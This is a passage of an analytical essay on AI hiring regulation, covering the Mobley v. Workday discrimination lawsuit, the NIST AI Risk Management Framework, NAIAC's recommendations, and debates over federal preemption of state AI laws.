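The lawsuit against Workday is based on older laws against job discrimination, which contain no controlling-factor test. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

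His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. He alleges this for race, age and disability, and a sex discrimination claim was added to the case in 2026. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday argued that these laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. If Workday's customers had given it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Mobley alleged, it was their agent and he could sue it directly.

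Lin compared this with an employer that sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and excludes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that without agency liability, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

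In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which people must opt into. It is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines this as meaning that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and the result was not a recommendation to hire. In addition, either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically.

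Workday replied that nobody could belong to the group because it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares an application with the job posting and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. A person with a "low" score could qualify, she wrote, because taking part in a decision is "broader than auto-rejections". Under that reading, applicants in all three hypothetical setups might be able to join, including those whose files a recruiter read. To win, they would still have to show that the software disadvantaged older people.

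Workday lost two more legal arguments in 2026. On March 6, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. On June 22, she held that California's civil rights law may cover applicants for jobs in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. At a hearing earlier that month, she had called Workday's position "odd". Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she thought it would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, the patchwork Workday's lobbyists have been trying to prevent.

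### Who answers for a ranking

On August 4, 2024, about three weeks after the agency ruling, Laufer told state legislators that developers "don't make consequential decisions", which is the point in dispute. The ruling keeps the division between developer and deployer but makes responsibility depend on each company's part in the screening. An employer that screens people only on criteria it chose itself remains responsible for those criteria, even if Workday's software does the sorting. But a developer can't avoid liability just by being the developer if its own AI helped choose who got an interview.

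The division still makes the case hard to prove, because the evidence is divided too. Workday tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that the testing is privileged because it was part of legal advice from Workday's lawyers. The underlying facts about how the tools perform are not privileged. The applicants' data belongs to the employers. Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court refused to make Workday hand over this data, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controls it and, in July, that Workday doesn't possess it either.

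Workday now relies on the resulting gap. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says it "made none of the decisions" at issue and that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

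Workday's best argument compares employers. The company says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that the AI caused them. But the comparison relies on what applicants remember hearing back. It doesn't compare how often older and younger people got through, so it can't show that the features are fair. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

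## The NIST framework and the call for one federal standard

Chakraborty's first example of risk-based governance in his 2022 post was NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is not binding, and NIST has no power to regulate companies. NIST wrote it on instructions from Congress and released it on January 26, 2023.

### How a company uses the framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Take the ranking tool from the previous section, which puts 1,000 applicants in order for a recruiter who reads only the top 50. A vendor that followed the framework would do roughly this:

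- Govern: decide who is responsible for the tool, who can stop its release and how much risk the company will accept. This function runs through the other three.
- Map: write down what the tool is for, who uses it and whom it could hurt. A good map would record that recruiters stop reading at 50.
- Measure: test for the problems that the mapping turned up. With only five of the 400 applicants over 40 in the top 50, older applicants get through at a rate of 1.25% and younger ones at 7.5%.
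- Manage: act on the results, perhaps by retraining the tool, limiting its use or withdrawing it, and keep checking after the sale.

The difficulty comes in moving from measuring a risk to managing it. Most people would call five out of 50 a fault. But suppose retraining raises the number to 15, so that 3.75% of older applicants and about 5.8% of younger ones get through. One vendor might keep working on the gap, and another might record it as acceptable and ship the tool. Both could truthfully say they had followed the framework, because NIST sets no pass mark. It advises organizations to stop developing and using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but leaves them to decide what is unacceptable.

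NIST had a reason for leaving this open. Tabassi, the head of its trustworthy AI program, told Congress in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* that fairness is hard to define because perceptions of it differ among cultures and may change with how a system is used. Tabassi also said that tolerance for error drops as the potential impact rises, which is the idea behind risk-based regulation.

The framework is not itself risk-based regulation. It has no list of high-risk uses like the EU Act's, and a company can apply it equally to a hiring tool or a spam filter. Someone other than NIST has to decide which uses carry legal duties and what happens to a company that ignores them. NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through "profiles". It released one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. NAIAC had mentioned hiring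 as a possible subject for a profile in 2023, but neither is about hiring.

The framework's text is also changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST said on its website in the summer of 2026 that a revision was in progress. NIST now uses "super intelligence" as its heading for the whole field, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 30, 2026) still lists the framework by its original name. NIST's summary of the White House instruction does not mention bias testing, and version 1.0 includes fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. If the revision weakens that part, a company's claim to follow the framework will mean less to job applicants.

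### What Chakraborty's committee recommended

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report*, delivered in May 2023, advised the White House to promote the framework in both government and business. It proposed an executive order directing at least three agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. For companies, it suggested training, procurement policies and conditions on federal funding. Such measures would make the framework much less voluntary for companies that needed it to win federal contracts.

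NAIAC later said President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put many of the committee's recommendations into practice, including that agencies across the federal government adopt the framework. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The committee also wanted to "internationalize" the framework through translations, workshops and technical help for foreign governments. It reasoned that governments increasingly viewed AI in terms of risk, so a common method could help the US and the EU cooperate on regulation and make it easier for American companies to comply abroad. Of the committee's recommendations, this one comes closest to the compatible rules Chakraborty had called for a year earlier. It appears under the theme of international cooperation, and he served on the working group for that theme. He also served on the workforce group, but not on the group for trustworthy AI,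 the theme that covers adoption of the framework in the US.

A common method would save some work, because the vendor of the ranking tool could reuse its age comparison in the technical documentation that the EU requires. But the EU would still classify the tool as high-risk and could fine the vendor for breaking the rules, while NIST could do neither.

The committee warned that the report does not necessarily represent each member's complete opinion, so it can't show what Chakraborty thought on points he hadn't addressed himself. It does contain a short statement that he alone signed. He wrote that AI tools could have "unintended and negative consequences", that people should "come together around balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches", and that policy must keep pace with the technology. He also thanked NIST's staff. Other members were more specific. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software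 industry group, praised the NIST framework by name, and Christina Montgomery of IBM endorsed risk-based regulation, but Chakraborty did not do either in his statement. It is the best evidence of his view as a private expert, though it is also his vaguest statement. His three-year term was due to end in April 2025, two months after he retired from Workday.

In October 2023 the committee issued a statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. According to NAIAC's summary, attention to such risks should not detract from existing risks and opportunities. This priority fits with a focus on uses such as hiring, but it leaves open how large the existential risk is. Like the report, the statement represents the committee's view, not necessarily Chakraborty's.

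### Workday cites the committee

A month after the report, Workday cited it twice in its paper on US policy, once to support "internationalizing" the framework and once to support its call for the government to use the framework and require it of vendors selling high-risk AI to federal agencies. Workday was already building the framework into its own process, so meeting the vendor requirement would have taken it less work than it would have taken a competitor starting from nothing.

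The committee had ties to Workday. The company's co-president sat on it, and in the acknowledgments the committee thanked Chandler Morse, among others, for supporting its work. The two documents also share wording. According to both, a skills-based approach to talent helps workers and employers "respond more nimbly to shifts in the economy", and both use similar terms for the lack of local detail in federal labor data. In the committee's report, these passages fall under the workforce theme, the subject of Chakraborty's other working group. Workday may have borrowed the language from the report, or its staff may have contributed to the original. Either way, the paper and the report are not independent sources. The recommendations still carry some weight of their own because the committee presented them as the consensus of 26 members, including a union official and several academics.

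### Rights or risk management

Four of those members, Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, welcomed many of the recommendations but said in a joint statement printed with the report that they had argued for a different foundation, one based on rights. Their model was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022. They wanted the country to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". They asked Congress for legislation, beginning with data privacy, and called for public-interest audits and new protections for workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire. Data & Society's *Member Perspective* reprints the statement with a disclaimer that it represents only its authors. Ballantyne and Pasquale sat on both of Chakraborty's working groups, so he had probably heard the argument before.

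Risk management weighs a tool's harms against its benefits and tries to reduce the harms, whereas a right rules out some uses however beneficial they are. Suppose a video interview tool misjudges 10% of applicants who stammer. A risk manager might get the figure down to 2%, note that the tool saves recruiters thousands of hours, and accept the remaining errors. Someone who starts from rights would reply that each applicant still misjudged is entitled to a fair assessment, however much time the tool saves, and that the employer should offer them another way to apply or stop using the tool.

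In practice the two approaches overlap. American discrimination law often lets an employer defend a practice that screens out a protected group by showing that the job requires it, which is a form of weighing. Risk-based systems also have fixed limits. The EU Act bans some practices outright, and Workday's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a "Prohibited Risk" category that includes threats to fundamental human rights. NAIAC's main report listed some beliefs that resemble rights, including that people deserve to know when a decision is automated and should always have recourse, such as human intervention.

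The more important difference is who sets the limit and who can enforce it. Under the NIST framework, a company chooses its own limit and can change it later, whereas a legal right belongs to the applicant, who may be able to sue the company.

The committee soon took up the four members' concern. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* lists "Rights-Respecting AI" among the committee's new areas of focus in June 2023, and the same four people made up that working group. Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) tried to combine the two approaches in *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*, a paper discussed at a committee meeting that September. They pointed out that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a government that adopts it has to set its own, and they argued that it must protect civil rights in doing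 so. Those rights would then limit the risk an agency could accept, and the framework would help the agency stay within that limit.

This is a sensible way to combine them. If it were applied to hiring, the vendor could no longer decide for itself whether 15 older applicants in the top 50 was enough. Someone would still have to write the criteria, because a general commitment to civil rights doesn't specify a number. The paper dealt only with the federal government's use of AI and did not represent the full committee's views. But NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), a list of archived documents, includes a formal recommendation with the same title from October 2023, so the subject did get beyond the four members who raised it.

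### What Workday's certificates show

Workday uses the NIST framework to guide its internal risk ratings. The company says the rating depends on factors such as whether a feature makes predictions about individual workers and whether it could affect their economic opportunities. It also says it reviews each use at least twice, while building the feature and again before anyone uses it.

Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, evaluated Workday's AI processes against the NIST framework, and Schellman certified this program under ISO 42001. *Trust by Design*, a 2026 post by Workday's chief responsible AI officer, cites these outside checks as evidence that customers don't have to rely on the company's word alone.

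The checks have some value, because an outside evaluator can look for proof that the reviews take place and that someone records the results. But an ISO 42001 certificate shows only that a company has procedures for managing AI risks. A particular tool can still be biased, just as a factory with a certified quality system can still make a defective item. The evaluation against the NIST framework can't settle whether a tool is biased either, since the framework has no pass mark for bias.

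Workday says it tests its own products for fairness. Its developers can use synthetic records or aggregate samples of a feature's outputs. It advises those deploying a feature to consider real outputs where they have them. Synthetic applicants may not resemble the people who apply to a given employer, so a test on them could miss a fault in how the feature ranks applicants.

Workday also says that it does not train its recruiting tools on protected characteristics such as age. That rules out one source of bias, but a tool that never sees an applicant's age can still give lower scores to applicants with long careers or old degrees. Comparing results for older and younger applicants at real employers would show whether Workday's tools do this, but the Mobley plaintiffs lack the age data to make that comparison. Workday's statement that there is "no evidence" of harm to protected groups would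 be more persuasive if the company published such a comparison.

The ISO certificate also weakens Workday's June 2023 argument against mandatory outside audits, which rested partly on the lack of agreed criteria. ISO published its standard that December, and Workday has since passed an outside assessment against it. Criteria now exist for auditing a company's procedures, but the criteria for auditing a hiring tool's results are less settled.

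### From compatible rules to preemption

In 2022, Chakraborty asked for "globally-harmonized" approaches among countries. In its June 2023 paper, Workday asked for rules that are "interoperable across borders", which is less demanding. Two countries' rules can differ and still be interoperable if a company can use the work it does for one regulator to satisfy the other. Workday's priority was a link with the EU Act's system for checking products. It then used its model bill to pursue similar consistency among the states. In 2026, it said it was working with federal and state lawmakers.

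Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, goes further than any of this, and a company can want matching laws without wanting preemption. A state that copies a model bill can later amend it, but a state loses that option if Congress preempts its law. Workday does not address preemption in either the 2023 paper or the 2026 post. The paper lists the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 federal bill that would have preempted many state privacy laws, among leading proposals. But Workday cited the bill for its focus on "consequential risk", so the citation is not an endorsement of preemption.

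The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous, and it asked for a legislative proposal to preempt laws that conflict with its policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs either the courts or Congress. The Justice Department has joined xAI's suit against Colorado, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asks Congress to preempt state AI laws the administration considers unduly burdensome.

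A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would reportedly leave employment uses of AI to the states. If Congress passed it in that form, the hiring laws in Connecticut, Illinois and New York City would probably survive. Companies that build general-purpose models might get a single national rule, while Workday's recruiting software would still be subject to laws that vary by state and city.

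### What a single standard would have to contain

Differing laws do create extra work. Connecticut's law probably covers the ranking tool, while New York City's might not, so a vendor has to analyze the same product again for each place, and its customers need different notices. Vendors can manage some of this. Workday lets customers control where a feature is available so that they can comply with local law, and a vendor can sometimes meet the strictest rule everywhere. Small vendors have fewer customers to spread the legal bills across, so differing laws may hurt Workday's smaller competitors more than Workday.

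Differences among state laws also help legislators see how different rules work. If Congress had set a single standard in early 2024, it might have adopted the controlling-factor test, which was then in bills before several states. Connecticut has since chosen wording that is harder for a vendor to avoid.

The main objection to preemption is that Congress could remove state protections and put little in their place. The NIST framework would be a poor substitute on its own because it is voluntary, so applicants can't sue a company for ignoring it and NIST can't punish the company. Federal discrimination law would remain, and much of Mobley's case relies on it. But a broad preemption law could remove the state notice rules, and without notice few applicants would know to bring such a case.

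Congress could instead set a minimum and let states go further. Companies would get less consistency, but applicants would keep any stronger protection their state gives them. A single national rule could also be a good bargain if it required notice and testing against published criteria, and gave an agency the staff to enforce both. The four dissenting members of NAIAC also wanted Congress to act, so a national standard need not be weak. Preempting state laws first and promising federal rules later would be a bad bargain, because applicants would have to wait for protection, as they now do in the EU, but without a set date.
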